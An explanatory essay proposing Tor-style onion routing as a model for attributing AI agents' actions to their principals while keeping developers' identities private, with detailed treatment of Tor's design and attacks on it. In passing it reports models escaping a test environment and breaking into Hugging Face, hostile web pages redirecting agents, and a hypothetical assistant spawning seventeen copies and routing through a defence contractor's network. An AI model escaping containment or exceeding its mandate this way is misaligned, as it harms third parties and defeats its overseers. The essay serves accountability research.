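# Onion routing as a model for attributing AI agents' actions without exposing their developers

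## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what attribution requires

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions with limited human direction. It may buy goods, publish posts, submit forms or call other software. Attribution means establishing who is responsible for such an action. This is often difficult because the evidence is split among several companies.

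Onion routing, the technique behind the anonymity network Tor, could be a model for handling the evidence needed to attribute an AI agent's actions. Tor passes a connection through a series of servers so that no single server sees both the user's address and the destination. A similar arrangement for agents would keep the record of who stands behind an agent separate from the record of what the agent did, and would let someone with proper authority combine them after harm occurs.

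### The parties

The developer builds the agent, the operator runs a particular copy of it, and the user gives it a task. The principal is the person or legal entity on whose authority the agent acts and who is legally responsible for it. The principal may be the developer, the operator or the user. When an employee sends a company's agent to buy paper, the employee is the user and the company is the principal. According to SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* (2026), adapted from a talk by the identity company's founder, however many models, tools and other agents take part, their authority traces back to a principal who is either a natural person or a legal entity with identifiable owners.

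One organisation can be an agent's developer, operator and principal at once, as OpenAI was when models it was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the intrusion, but Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the platform did not at first know which model was responsible.

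A court distinguished an AI agent's user from its developer in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser contains an assistant that can shop for customers. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, threw the order out on 4 August. The court said it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

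Even here the operator is hard to identify. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the browser runs on the customer's own machine, but the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions back. The ruling is also narrow. It interprets the word "access" in computer-crime law at a preliminary stage of the case, and does not decide who should pay if an agent buys the wrong thing.

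Hiding the developer and hiding the principal are separate aims. If thousands of people use the same shopping assistant, knowing who developed it reveals almost nothing about which of them sent it. But a small firm that runs its own software is both developer and principal, so identifying one identifies the other.

Suppose a two-person studio builds an agent to buy materials for client projects and runs it from its office. For its reasoning, the agent calls a language model hosted by another company, the model provider. One week, the agent places a string of fraudulent orders at an online shop. The two developers may have planned the fraud, a hostile web page may have fed the agent new instructions, or the agent may have pursued a badly worded goal too far. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, distinguish intentional from unintentional harm by what the operator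 wanted, and observe that the injured party faces the same gap in both cases. Here, the shop can see the fraudulent orders but can't tell whose agent placed them.

### Attribution as two links

Researchers differ on where a trace should end. Chocron and colleagues define attribution as finding the operator who deployed the agent, and their method leads to an account at the model provider. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the trace to reach a human principal, and they call the task of tying every AI action to one "thin identity". An account doesn't establish who that person is, since the account holder may have registered under a false name or be working for someone else.

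He, Shan and colleagues (2026) give the most useful breakdown in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which describes China's agent-identity system. They hold that only attribution carries legal force, and they divide it into a link from the action to the agent and a link from the agent to the principal. A legal proceeding then connects the two links.

Linking an action to an agent requires an action log, a record made at the time of what the agent did, when, and under which identifier. Ordinary logs tend to leave out too much. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give the example of a log entry that reads "payment executed" but doesn't show who approved the payment. They would have each participant record its own part. The user's side would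 keep prompts and approvals, the agent would record its decisions and any tasks it handed on, and the service (the website or application receiving the request) would record the outcome. An agent's own log is useful for diagnosis, but they point out that it cannot by itself prove anything to a third party. The shop needs evidence that neither it nor the studio could have made up afterwards.

Linking the agent to its principal requires an earlier record, made when the studio registered the agent. A registry checks who the principal is and stores the result with an identifier for the agent. If the shop sees a different identifier from the one on the identity record, someone has to keep a join key, the value that connects the two. Using the join key with authority to reveal the principal is called an opening.

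Neither link is enough without the other. If the shop can prove only that agent 4417 placed all thirty-one bad orders, it can block the agent but has nobody to claim the money from. Even if the registry lists the studio as an agent's owner, the shop can't single out the studio from the other registered owners without a log that ties the orders to that agent.

Agents also make both links less reliable in ways that human customers do not. Arbel and colleagues stress that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so someone who traces an act carelessly may blame the wrong agent's principal. When an agent's helpers all share its signing key, He and colleagues concede, an act can be traced only to the whole cluster, not to the helper that acted. They add that a specific principal may not be the responsible one, because someone may have lent their name.

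### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

Engineers treat anonymity as relative to an observer. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines an individual as anonymous when an observer cannot identify that individual within a set of others, the anonymity set. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011) says anonymity requires a group of subjects with potentially the same attributes. If a registry has vouched for 50,000 agents and the shop learns only that its customer is one of them, the studio's anonymity set has 50,000 members. If the agent also discloses that it works for a design firm, the set may shrink to a few hundred. A delivery address in a small town could reduce it to one, even without a name.

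A pseudonym, such as "agent 4417", identifies an agent or principal without naming it. It lets the shop count orders, extend credit to a reliable customer and turn away a bad one. But it also links a customer's orders into a history, and one slip, such as having a parcel sent to the studio's street address, attaches a name to all of it.

Two records are unlinkable if an observer cannot tell whether they concern the same party. Cooper and colleagues specify that the observer must be unable to tell with enough probability for the answer to be useful, which makes unlinkability a matter of degree. If the agent uses a new pseudonym at each shop, two shops that compare their customer lists will find no match between the pseudonyms. If it uses a new one for every order, even a single shop cannot connect its purchases. But the shop then cannot recognise the agent after a bad order, unless the design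 includes some other way to exclude it. A registry may still be able to link records that look unrelated to every shop.

### Signatures, credentials and zero-knowledge proofs

A public-key signature uses two matching numbers, a private key that the agent keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. Software computes a third number, the signature, from the private key and the text of an order. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact text. The check fails if somebody changes the price by a cent, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key. A shop that keeps signed orders therefore has evidence that it could not have forged, but this evidence does not show whose key it is, or whether a thief or a hostile web page had taken control of the agent.

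A credential supplies part of what is missing. The registry checks the studio's papers and signs a statement such as "the holder of this public key acts for a verified principal". The agent shows the statement to the shop, then signs a random number that the shop chooses, to prove that it holds the matching private key and has not just copied someone else's credential. The shop can check the registry's signature without contacting the registry. The statement need not contain a name, and it can cover other facts. SpruceID gives the example of an agent that buys age-restricted goods and proves only that the person behind it is old enough.

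An ordinary credential is the same string of digits every time the agent shows it, so it works as a pseudonym even if nobody intended that. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. The man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. The friend can see the colours, so he always answers correctly. A bluffer would be right half the time, and would survive twenty rounds with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The man ends up convinced that the balls differ, but still does not know which one is red.

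Cryptographers do something similar with equations, and software can compress the rounds into a single message. In a suitable scheme, the studio's agent can prove that it holds a valid credential from the registry without showing it, and two shops that compare the proofs cannot tell from them whether they dealt with the same agent.

### Why some want to stay unnamed and others want to trace them

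The people behind agents have ordinary reasons for discretion. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, mentions a contractor who is looking for new work and doesn't want current clients to find out. An agent's requests can also expose more than browsing does. Visits to airline websites show that someone may travel. If that person instructs an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer's knowledge, the instruction also reveals the condition and the job search.

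He and colleagues extend the point to small businesses, which have reason not to give their legal identity to every platform their agents use, because online platforms have a record of exploiting such information commercially. A supplier that recognises the studio and sees how urgently it is buying can raise the price. A competitor that sees the orders may work out which client is about to launch a product. Harassment is also a worry, because a two-person business may be registered at somebody's home. These arguments rest on plausible cases, not on data about how often small operators come to harm.

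Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, and also lists security and commerce. The wish to identify agents is not always about harm, since an agent that compares prices and pays without anyone seeing an advertisement upsets some business models. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the "know your customer" rules that make financial firms tie transactions to identifiable people. A trace can also help before any lawsuit. Chocron and colleagues note that a model provider that can find the responsible deployment could warn its operator, slow the deployment down or cut it off.

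Few agents currently disclose what they are or whom they represent. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, found no verified disclosure of either in 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Both the figure and the classification are the company's own. If they are roughly right, a shop that refused every unidentified agent would mostly turn away honest customers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes from its case studies that responsibility in agent systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs.

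The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because they need different facts at different times. At checkout, the shop needs to know whether the agent has authority to buy, which, as Flanagan observes, does not necessarily require knowing who granted it. The name matters later, if the order turns out to be fraudulent. SpruceID, which sells identity systems, compares the arrangement to a bank that holds its customers' details and discloses them on lawful request, but does not share them with every merchant.

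### What each observer sees

Five parties could learn something about the studio: its network provider, the model provider, the registry, the shop and a court. Some of the information is already split between them. Chocron and colleagues describe an "observability gap", in which the injured side sees the agent's behaviour but not the account behind it, while the model provider sees the account and the calls to its model but not what the agent does elsewhere. Nobody designed this gap to protect privacy, and the shop has no agreed way to link the agent's behaviour to the account.

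Encryption does not hide everything from an observer. Cooper and colleagues define traffic analysis as inference from the timing, size, direction and frequency of messages, which works even when the observer cannot read them. What the registry can see depends on how services check credentials. SpruceID warns that if the body that issues credentials also runs the system that processes them, it can see every transaction. The table compares what each party sees from its own position with what it could learn if the agent gave the studio's legal name with every request and everyone filed their records under that name.

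| Observer | What it sees from its own position | What it could learn if nothing were separated |
|---|---|---|
| Network provider | The subscriber's name, the addresses the agent contacts, the timing and volume of traffic | Which connections belong to the studio's agent, and how its trade with each shop rises and falls |
| Model provider | The studio's account, the prompts and the replies | Which outside orders and complaints match those prompts, and which clients they concern |
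| Registry | The studio's identity and its agent's identifier | Every shop the agent visits, if each credential check passes through the registry |
| Shop | The orders, payment details and delivery address | Who the studio is and, by comparing records with other shops, what it buys elsewhere |
| Court | Only what the parties bring to it or hand over on its order | The whole chain from a fraudulent order to the two people in the studio |

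The court is the only one of the five that becomes involved after the event, and it depends on the records the others have kept. If the shop discarded its signed orders, or the registry never checked the studio's papers, a court order will not restore the missing link.

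## How Tor keeps a user's origin apart from the destination

On the ordinary internet, each packet carries the addresses of both its origin and its destination. Encryption hides a message's contents but leaves these addresses readable so that machines along the way can route it. Anyone who watches those machines can therefore see who is communicating with whom.

In 1981 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a solution for electronic mail. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of servers called mixes. Each mix removes one layer from the messages it receives, holds them for a while, and sends them on in a different order. Someone watching a mix sees messages go in and come out but cannot match them, because they look different and their order has changed.

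Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson observe in *Tor* (2004), the paper that introduced Tor, that mail systems built on Chaum's idea resist even adversaries who watch the whole network. But the delay that protects the sender also makes these systems too slow for web browsing. A single server that removes the user's address from each request before forwarding it is much faster, but its users have to trust it completely because it sees both the origin and the destination.

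Onion routing, which researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed in the 1990s, is fast and doesn't depend on one trusted server. *Anonymous Connections and Onion Routing* (Reed, Syverson and Goldschlag, 1998) describes an "onion", a layered block of data that the user's software builds before it sends anything else. Each layer is encrypted for one server on the route and contains the next server's address and material for making an encryption key. Each server removes its own layer and forwards the rest, so it can identify only its two neighbours on the route. The researchers wanted privacy for companies as well as individuals, for example so that two firms could keep the existence of a collaboration confidential.

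In the early onion routing design, a hostile server could record the traffic passing through it, then break into the later servers on the route and force them to decrypt the recording. Tor fixed this by having the user's software agree on a new, temporary key with each server in turn.

### The directory and the cells

Tor's servers are called relays, and volunteers run most of them. The user's software needs a list of relays and their public keys before it can use them. Each relay sends a signed description of itself to a small group of directory servers run by independent parties, which combine the descriptions into one list and sign it. The user's software comes with the directory servers' keys and should accept a list only if enough of those servers have signed it.

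This arrangement guards against two attacks. If anyone could add relays without limit, an adversary could take over the network by creating thousands of them. If different users received different lists, an adversary could give one target a list of hostile relays. Users still have to trust the directory servers, since anyone who controlled more than half of them could add any number of hostile relays to the list. Tor had three directory servers in 2004. 1AEO's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, which a relay operator compiles from Tor's public data, counted nine in November 2026.

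Tor sends data in cells. In the 2004 design, every cell is 512 bytes long, so an observer can't learn anything about a cell's contents from its size. Each cell's header has a number identifying its circuit, which is one user's path through the network. The number changes on every link between relays, so the first and last relays can't discover that they share a circuit by comparing numbers.

### Building a circuit one relay at a time

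Suppose someone at the two-person studio wants to check a supplier's prices without the supplier finding out who is looking. They open Tor Browser, which sends its traffic through Tor. The software picks an entry relay, a middle relay and an exit relay from the directory.

The user's software first contacts the entry relay, and the two create a shared secret key using Diffie–Hellman. The method uses two public numbers, g and a large prime p. The user's software picks a secret number x and sends the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. The relay picks a secret number y and sends the remainder for gʸ. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by p, and both get the remainder for gˣʸ.

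With g = 5, p = 23, x = 6 and y = 15, the software sends 8, the relay sends 19, and both compute the shared value 2. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees both transmitted values cannot feasibly work out the shared one. The software also uses the relay's public key from the directory to encrypt its half of the exchange, so only the genuine relay can complete it.

The software then sends the entry relay an encrypted instruction to extend the circuit to the middle relay. The instruction includes the first half of a new key exchange, which only the middle relay can decrypt. The entry relay forwards this half and returns the middle relay's reply. The user now shares one key with the entry relay and a different key with the middle relay, although the middle relay has dealt directly only with the entry relay. The software repeats the procedure through both relays to reach the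 exit relay, and ends up with three keys.

To send data, the user's software encrypts a cell with the exit relay's key, then the middle relay's, then the entry relay's. Each relay removes one layer of encryption and forwards the rest. For replies, each relay adds a layer and the user's software removes all three. A cell's bytes differ on every link, so someone who records traffic in two places can't match cells by comparing their bytes.

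When the circuit closes, the relays and the user's software delete the keys. An adversary who recorded the traffic and seizes a relay a week later will therefore find nothing there to decrypt it with, a property known as forward secrecy. To trace a circuit by seizing relays, the adversary would have to seize each one before the circuit closed. Dingledine and colleagues add that sending circuits through several countries makes this harder to do by legal means. They mention the Java Anon Proxy, another anonymity service, which a German court forced to build a backdoor into its servers.

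Tor has since replaced its original method of agreeing on keys. David (2026), in *[RELEASE] Tor 0.4.9.5 stable*, notes that relays no longer support the old method. But Tor still builds circuits one relay at a time.

### One request through three relays

When the person at the studio enters the supplier's web address, the software sends the exit relay a request through the circuit to connect to that site. Only the exit relay can read the request. It looks up the site's numerical address, opens an ordinary internet connection and reports back. The request for the page then follows the same path, and the page returns along it.

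The exit relay needs to do the address lookup. Dingledine and colleagues warned that some programs looked up the address themselves before handing the connection to Tor, which revealed the destination to whoever ran the lookup service. Even when the exit relay does the lookup, another company may see the destination. 1AEO estimates that Google's servers handle about 10% of exit relays' lookups. For those lookups, Google can see which site someone wants, but the request comes from the exit relay, not the user.

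The table shows what each party can see from its own position.

| Observer | User's network address | Website | What else it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's network provider | Yes | No | That the user is connecting to Tor, and the timing and volume of the traffic |
| Entry relay | Yes | No | The middle relay's address, and the timing and volume of the traffic |
| Middle relay | No | No | The addresses of the entry and exit relays |
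| Exit relay | No | Yes | The middle relay's address, and the page itself if the site doesn't encrypt its connections |
| Website | No | Yes | The exit relay's address, the request, and anything the user types in |

The middle relay has the least information about a connection, but it separates the entry relay from the exit relay. If circuits had only two relays, each operator would know the other relay's address, and both could be certain that pooling their records would reveal who had visited which site. With a relay between them, the entry relay's operator doesn't know which exit relay's operator to approach.

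Many users want to hide the websites they visit from their network provider. *The future of private browsing...according to Tor users!* (pavel, 2026) reports on a survey that more than 50,000 Tor Browser users completed. The most common motive, which 53% selected, was avoiding surveillance by their internet provider. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of all users. As the first row of the table shows, the provider can still see that a customer is using Tor, which the 2004 design did not try to hide.

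Tor also hides only what the network would otherwise reveal. If the person at the studio logs in to the supplier's site, the supplier knows who they are. Dingledine and colleagues consider this useful because it lets a user prove their identity to the service while staying anonymous to the network.

### Relays do not check who the user is

When the user's software and a relay agree on a key, only the relay proves its identity. The user has no account and presents no credential or long-term public key. The entry relay sees the user's network address, but Tor doesn't collect names, so there is no list of users that could be leaked or handed over.

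For the same reason, the Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, has to estimate how many people use the network. It bases its estimates on the number of requests that users' software makes to relays (Tor Metrics, *Users*). *Tor is Powered by you*, a fundraising post by arturom (2026), puts the average for January to September 2026 at more than 4 million users at any given moment. In May 2004 the network had at most several hundred users.

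A relay that doesn't know its users also has trouble turning away bad ones. In November 2026 an attacker overwhelmed relays across the network by opening a huge number of circuits. The Tor Project's *Security Release 0.4.9.17* (2026) says the attack affected most relay operators and "is not an easy problem to address". Dingledine and colleagues had foreseen attacks of this general kind and suggested that relays could limit how quickly they accept new circuits, or make each user's computer solve a small puzzle first. Neither measure requires relays to identify users, but they noted that limiting new circuits could also slow down honest users. Websites have a related problem with abuse that reaches them through exit relays.

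### What Tor does not protect against

Tor's threat model, the set of adversaries it is meant to withstand, includes one who can watch part of the network's traffic, run some relays and break into others. It excludes an adversary who can watch all of the traffic, and Tor does not claim to protect a user against someone who watches both ends of that user's connection.

Layers of encryption don't help in that case, because they leave the timing almost unchanged. When the supplier's page loads, a burst of data leaves the website and a similar burst reaches the studio moments later. An observer at both ends can compare the two patterns without decrypting anything. Chaum's mixes blurred such patterns by holding messages back, but the same delay would make browsing painfully slow. Tor's designers also considered padding, or sending dummy data to disguise the real traffic, but left it out because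 they thought it would add too much traffic for an uncertain benefit.

Tor's designers distinguish traffic confirmation from traffic analysis. In traffic confirmation, an observer already suspects that a particular person is visiting a particular site, and watches both ends to check. In traffic analysis, the observer uses traffic patterns to work out where to look. Tor is designed to prevent only traffic analysis. Reed and colleagues had set the same limit in 1998.

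An observer can watch both ends of a Tor connection without running a relay. *Who Carries Tor?* (Wang and Cho, 2026) studies the large networks that carry internet traffic between other networks, and warns that a small number of them may be able to see substantial fractions of the traffic entering and leaving Tor.

### The odds of choosing two hostile relays

An adversary who runs relays can also end up at both ends of a circuit by chance. If the adversary controls m of the network's N relays and the user's software chooses relays at random, the chance that the adversary controls the entry relay is m/N, and the chance for the exit relay is about the same. Dingledine and colleagues state that the adversary can correlate at most (m/N)² of the traffic, which is the product of these two chances.

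With 10% of the relays, the adversary can therefore expect to control both ends of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of circuits. The risk grows as a user builds more circuits. If each one is an independent draw, the chance that the adversary controls both ends of at least one of the first 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 circuits it is about 95%. In the 2004 design, the software considered switching to a new circuit once a minute, so a busy user could get through 100 circuits in less than two hours.

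If a user stays on one circuit for a long time, the exit relay can link all the requests on it as coming from the same person, but changing circuits often gives hostile relays more chances to be on the user's path. Tor's designers recognised this dilemma and left it as an open question.

Tor later adopted guards to deal with this. A guard is an entry relay that the user's software keeps for weeks or months while still changing the middle and exit relays. In the example, 90% of users choose an honest guard, and the adversary's relays cannot observe both ends of their circuits while they keep it. The other 10% choose a hostile guard, and about one in ten of their circuits will also have a hostile exit. The table compares the results over 100 circuits.

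| | New entry relay for every circuit | Same guard throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposed circuits per user | 1 | 1 |
| Users with at least one exposed circuit | 63% | About 10% |
| Average exposed circuits among those users | About 1.6 | About 10 |

Guards concentrate exposed circuits among fewer users but don't reduce the total number of them. This works well if the first exposure does most of the damage, as it would for an employee who contacts a journalist. It works less well if the harm builds up with every visit an observer records, because the exposed tenth of users reveal much more than they would without guards.

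A long-term guard also receives connections from the same user's address day after day, and an adversary who identifies a user's guard has a specific machine to attack. Each change of guard also weakens the protection. If 10% of guards are hostile, a user who has had ten randomly chosen guards has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of having had at least one hostile guard.

### Relays and their weights in 2026

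1AEO counted 10,176 Tor relays on 14 November 2026. Of these, 2,861 could serve as exits and 3,032 as guards, and both counts include 469 relays that could serve as either. In May 2004, Tor had 32 relays.

Today's software favours relays with more bandwidth, meaning those that can carry more data per second, because choosing all relays with equal probability would slow users down and leave fast relays underused. The directory gives each relay a weight that reflects its bandwidth, and a relay with twice the weight of another in the same position gets about twice as many circuits. The 2004 formula therefore has to be adjusted, so that the adversary's chance of controlling both ends of a circuit is roughly its share of the guard weight multiplied by its share of the exit weight. An adversary with 5% of the guard weight and 20% of the exit weight would also control both ends of about 1% of circuits,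 and might need only a few fast machines to do it.

The formula counts all the relays that one adversary controls, regardless of who officially owns them. In October 2026, for example, intruders took over 333 exit relays, roughly 10% of the total, according to KABA's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026), a first-hand account by a user who noticed the attack. They redirected connections that used SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijacked Over 300 Tor Exit Relays to Intercept SSH Connections* (2026) reports that the intruders stole passwords from users who accepted a changed host key, the key that identifies a remote computer.

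If all exit relays had equal weight, about one circuit in ten would have ended at a hijacked relay, and someone who used 20 circuits would have had an 88% chance of using one at least once. But an exit relay doesn't receive the user's address, so the intruders would also have needed to watch the entry side to connect visits with users.

KABA's timeline is also worrying because the intruders were discovered through their tampering with connections. They got into the machines in August and began intercepting connections on 2 October. The Tor Project marked the relays as bad exits on 4 October, after KABA's software had warned that a remote computer's key had changed. No such warning would have appeared if the intruders had only recorded the timing of the traffic.

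Tor has a partial defence against common ownership of relays. Operators can declare that their relays belong to one "family", and users' software then avoids putting two of them in the same circuit. David's release notes describe a new version of this system, in which relays prove their membership with a shared secret key. The defence works for operators who are open about what they run, but an intruder who takes over other people's relays will not declare them as a family.

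Hosting companies are another point of concentration. Nobody has established how the October intruders got in, though KABA mentions an unconfirmed theory that they broke into a hosting company. According to 1AEO, the three largest hosting networks have 29.8% of Tor's total weight and the ten largest have 57.5%. An adversary who could watch every relay in the top three would see both ends of about 9% of circuits (0.298²), if those networks had the same share of guards as of exits. The true figure would differ, partly because Tor restricts which relays can share a circuit.

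### Tagging attacks and Counter Galois Onion

Tor's original encryption also allowed an attacker to improve on these odds. *Counter Galois Onion* (nickm, 2025), by one of Tor's developers, explains the weakness. Each relay encrypted or decrypted a cell by combining it with a secret stream of bits using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker who flipped bits in the encrypted cell would therefore flip the same bits in the decrypted one, even without knowing the secret stream. For example, if the data is 1010 and the stream is 0110, the encrypted result is 1100. If the attacker flips the last two bits to make 1111, decryption gives 1001, which is the original data with its last two bits flipped.

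In a tagging attack, a hostile entry relay flips a chosen pattern of bits in a cell. If the exit relay is honest, the cell is garbled and the circuit fails. But if the same attacker controls the exit relay, they reverse the pattern and recover the original cell, which immediately confirms that both relays are on the same circuit. The attacker can also use the pattern to send the user's network address from the entry relay to the exit relay.

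When a circuit fails, the user's software tries a new one, so the attacker can keep breaking circuits until the software picks a hostile exit. In the 10% example, a user with a hostile guard would normally have one circuit in ten exposed. Under a tagging attack, every circuit that works is exposed, and the attacker's share of all traffic could rise from 1% to as much as 10%. The software would need about ten attempts for each working circuit. It logs warnings when too many circuits fail, but nickm notes that it also gives false alarms when somebody floods the network.

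In 2004, Dingledine and colleagues argued that an attacker could learn nothing from tagging that timing would not reveal anyway. Nickm takes tagging more seriously because timing gives only a probable match, while a tag gives a definite one before the user has requested a page.

The replacement, Counter Galois Onion (CGO), treats each cell as a single block, so changing any part of an encrypted cell scrambles all of it. Each cell's encryption also depends on the cells before it, so one altered cell makes all later ones unreadable too, and a hostile exit relay can no longer reverse the damage.

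On a circuit of three relays, existing ciphers of this type needed about six encryptions and six hashes (calculations that produce a short fingerprint of the data) for every cell, compared with three encryptions and one hash in the old system. CGO needs less computation because it resists tampering in only one operation, either encryption or decryption, and Tor has the relays use the resistant one.

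CGO also fixes two smaller problems. Under the old system, the keys stayed the same for as long as a circuit was open, which was usually minutes but sometimes days. Someone who stole a key during that time could decrypt everything the circuit had already carried. CGO changes the keys after every cell and discards the old ones. The old system used a 4-byte code to detect altered cells, and an attacker had a one in four billion chance of forging it. CGO replaces it with a 16-byte code.

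Tor called for a replacement in 2012, according to Degabriele, Melloni and colleagues (2025), who designed CGO, but the first stable version of Tor that could use CGO came out in February 2026. Both the user's software and the relay have to support it. In June, ahf (2026) announced in *Sunsetting Tor 0.4.8* that older versions would soon stop working on the network, and by mid-November 1AEO found every relay running the new series. Nickm cautions that the mathematical proof of CGO's security is recent and needs more scrutiny, but thinks CGO is unlikely to be weaker than what it replaced. An observer at both ends can still match the timing of the traffic, because doing so doesn't require changing any cell.

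## What carries over from Tor to agents, and what has to be added

Tor applies a general rule that *The Decoupling Principle* (Schmitt, Iyengar and colleagues, 2022) describes as always separating "who you are from what you do". The paper credits Chaum as one of the first to design systems this way. Each party should have only the information it needs for its job. Architectural decoupling splits up a system's functions, so that checking whether someone may use a network is separate from carrying their traffic. Institutional decoupling divides the remaining information among organisations that don't share it.

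Schmitt and colleagues test a system by asking whether each party holds sensitive information about the user's identity, the user's activity, or both. The system passes if only the user holds both. A virtual private network (VPN) fails because it sends all of a customer's traffic through one company's server, which sees both the customer's address and the sites they visit. Apple's iCloud Private Relay, launched in 2021, passes. Apple runs the first relay, which sees the user's address, and one of three other companies runs the second, which may see the name of the site.

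Disclosure is still possible under decoupling. Schmitt and colleagues accept that a government could require all of Private Relay's operators to pool what they know. They argue that this moves the decision about disclosure from software design to law and public debate. An authorised trace of an AI agent would pool information in the same way. Tor's designers treat such pooling as an attack, but an attribution system has to allow it under some conditions and prevent it under all others.

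### Listing who can see what

*Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy* (RFC 9614), by Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, turns the rule into a method called privacy partitioning. It was published by the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of internet protocols. The paper defines a context as a set of information together with everyone who has access to it. A designer lists the contexts in a system and marks the information that could identify a user or link one context to another. The designer then rearranges the system until only the user can see both their identity and their activity.

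One of their examples is Oblivious HTTP, which sends web requests through two parties. Suppose the studio's drawing software sends crash reports to the company that makes it. If it sends them directly, the company also receives the studio's network address. With Oblivious HTTP, the software encrypts each report for a server called the gateway, but sends it to a relay that a different company runs. The relay forwards the report to the gateway, which decrypts it and passes it to the software company's own server, the target.

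| Context | Who takes part | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Client to relay | The studio's software, the relay | The studio's network address, and the timing and size of its messages |
| Client to gateway | The studio's software, the relay, the gateway | The encrypted report, which the relay cannot read |
| Relay to gateway | The relay, the gateway | The relay's address, on a connection that may carry many customers' reports |
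| Client to target | The studio's software, the gateway, the target | The report itself |

The relay sees the studio's address but can't read the report. The gateway can read the report but sees only the relay's address, which the studio shares with the relay's other customers. The relay can also see which gateway the studio's software reports to. Kühlewind and colleagues suggest that people who don't trust a relay with that information use a longer chain, as Tor does.

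If the operators of the relay and the gateway compare what they see, they can match every report to its sender. Kühlewind and colleagues concede that no technical measure in a protocol can currently guarantee that two organisations are not colluding. They recommend contracts, audits and keeping fewer logs. Adding parties makes collusion harder, but it can also mean that users have to trust more organisations.

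Partitioning also interferes with existing ways of stopping abuse. Many websites decide whether to block a request by looking at its content and network address together, which no longer works once the address is missing. The website then needs other evidence about the sender, which for an agent could be a credential.

### The registry, the log and the join key

*Genuine onion* (2015), a paper on using Tor to authenticate websites, says that Tor "separates identification from routing", because only the first relay can read the user's address and only the last can read the destination's. In a system for agents, the registry resembles the first relay, since it records who the principal is but not what the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar legal registry, which would hold a verifiable identity for each registered agent and a history of events such as changes of ownership,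 but would not need to record every confidential action.

The shop's action log resembles Tor's exit relay. It records that agent 4417 ordered forty sheets of plywood at 10:42, but not on whose behalf. The join key connects the two ends, as the circuit does in Tor.

An entry relay carries all of a user's traffic, so its operator can record the timing of every message. A registry has an advantage here, because if it issues a credential in January and plays no part in a purchase in March, it has no traffic from the purchase to record. Kühlewind and colleagues list separation in time as one technique for keeping contexts apart. The advantage disappears if shops contact the registry each time they check a credential.

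But Tor is a poor guide to how long keys should be kept. Its relays delete their keys when a circuit closes, so nobody can trace the connection later by seizing the relays. A shop that discovers a fraud after six weeks needs the link to still exist. Someone therefore has to keep the join key for months or years, and a thief or a dishonest employee could misuse it at any point in that time. A join key kept for three years is exposed about 150,000 times as long as a circuit that lasts ten minutes.

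The entry relay and the registry also hold different information about the user. The relay receives a network address, which may belong to a whole office or household, and finding the subscriber's name usually means asking the internet provider. The registry already has the user's name and documents to support it. A leak from the registry would do more harm, but a trace through it would also reveal more about who the user is.

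Arbel and colleagues begin with an imagined case that shows how little investigators can learn from a network address. In 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been connecting through nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. The investigators have found the right house, but nobody can tell which AI was responsible. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the route.

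A pseudonym does not hide a network address. If agent 4417 places an order from the studio's office, the shop's server records the office's address. To hide the address, the studio would need Tor or a similar relay in addition to the registry.

Tor is also designed so that only the user's software has complete information about the path, and Kühlewind and colleagues likewise expect the client to be the only party that can link everything. The studio may have less complete information about its own agent's path, because the agent chooses the shops and may hand parts of the task to other agents.

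The model provider may know both who its customer is and what the customer's agent does. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose depends on this. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive signal in content that the agent will read, and the provider searches for it in the session logs it keeps under each customer's account. By the test in *The Decoupling Principle*, the provider is in much the same position as a VPN company. Tor has no equivalent of this provider, and adding a registry would not change what the provider sees. The studio could avoid the problem by running a model on its own computer. It could also reach a hosted model through a relay, but the provider would then need a way to charge customers without identifying them.

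Finally, agents' actions leave lasting records. An exit relay has no need to keep the requests it forwards, but a shop keeps its orders for accounting and returns, including any delivery address that points to the studio. Kühlewind and colleagues describe the same problem with Oblivious HTTP. If a crash report contains the user's email address, the recipient learns who sent it, even though the relay hides the user's network address.

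### When the exit operator takes the blame

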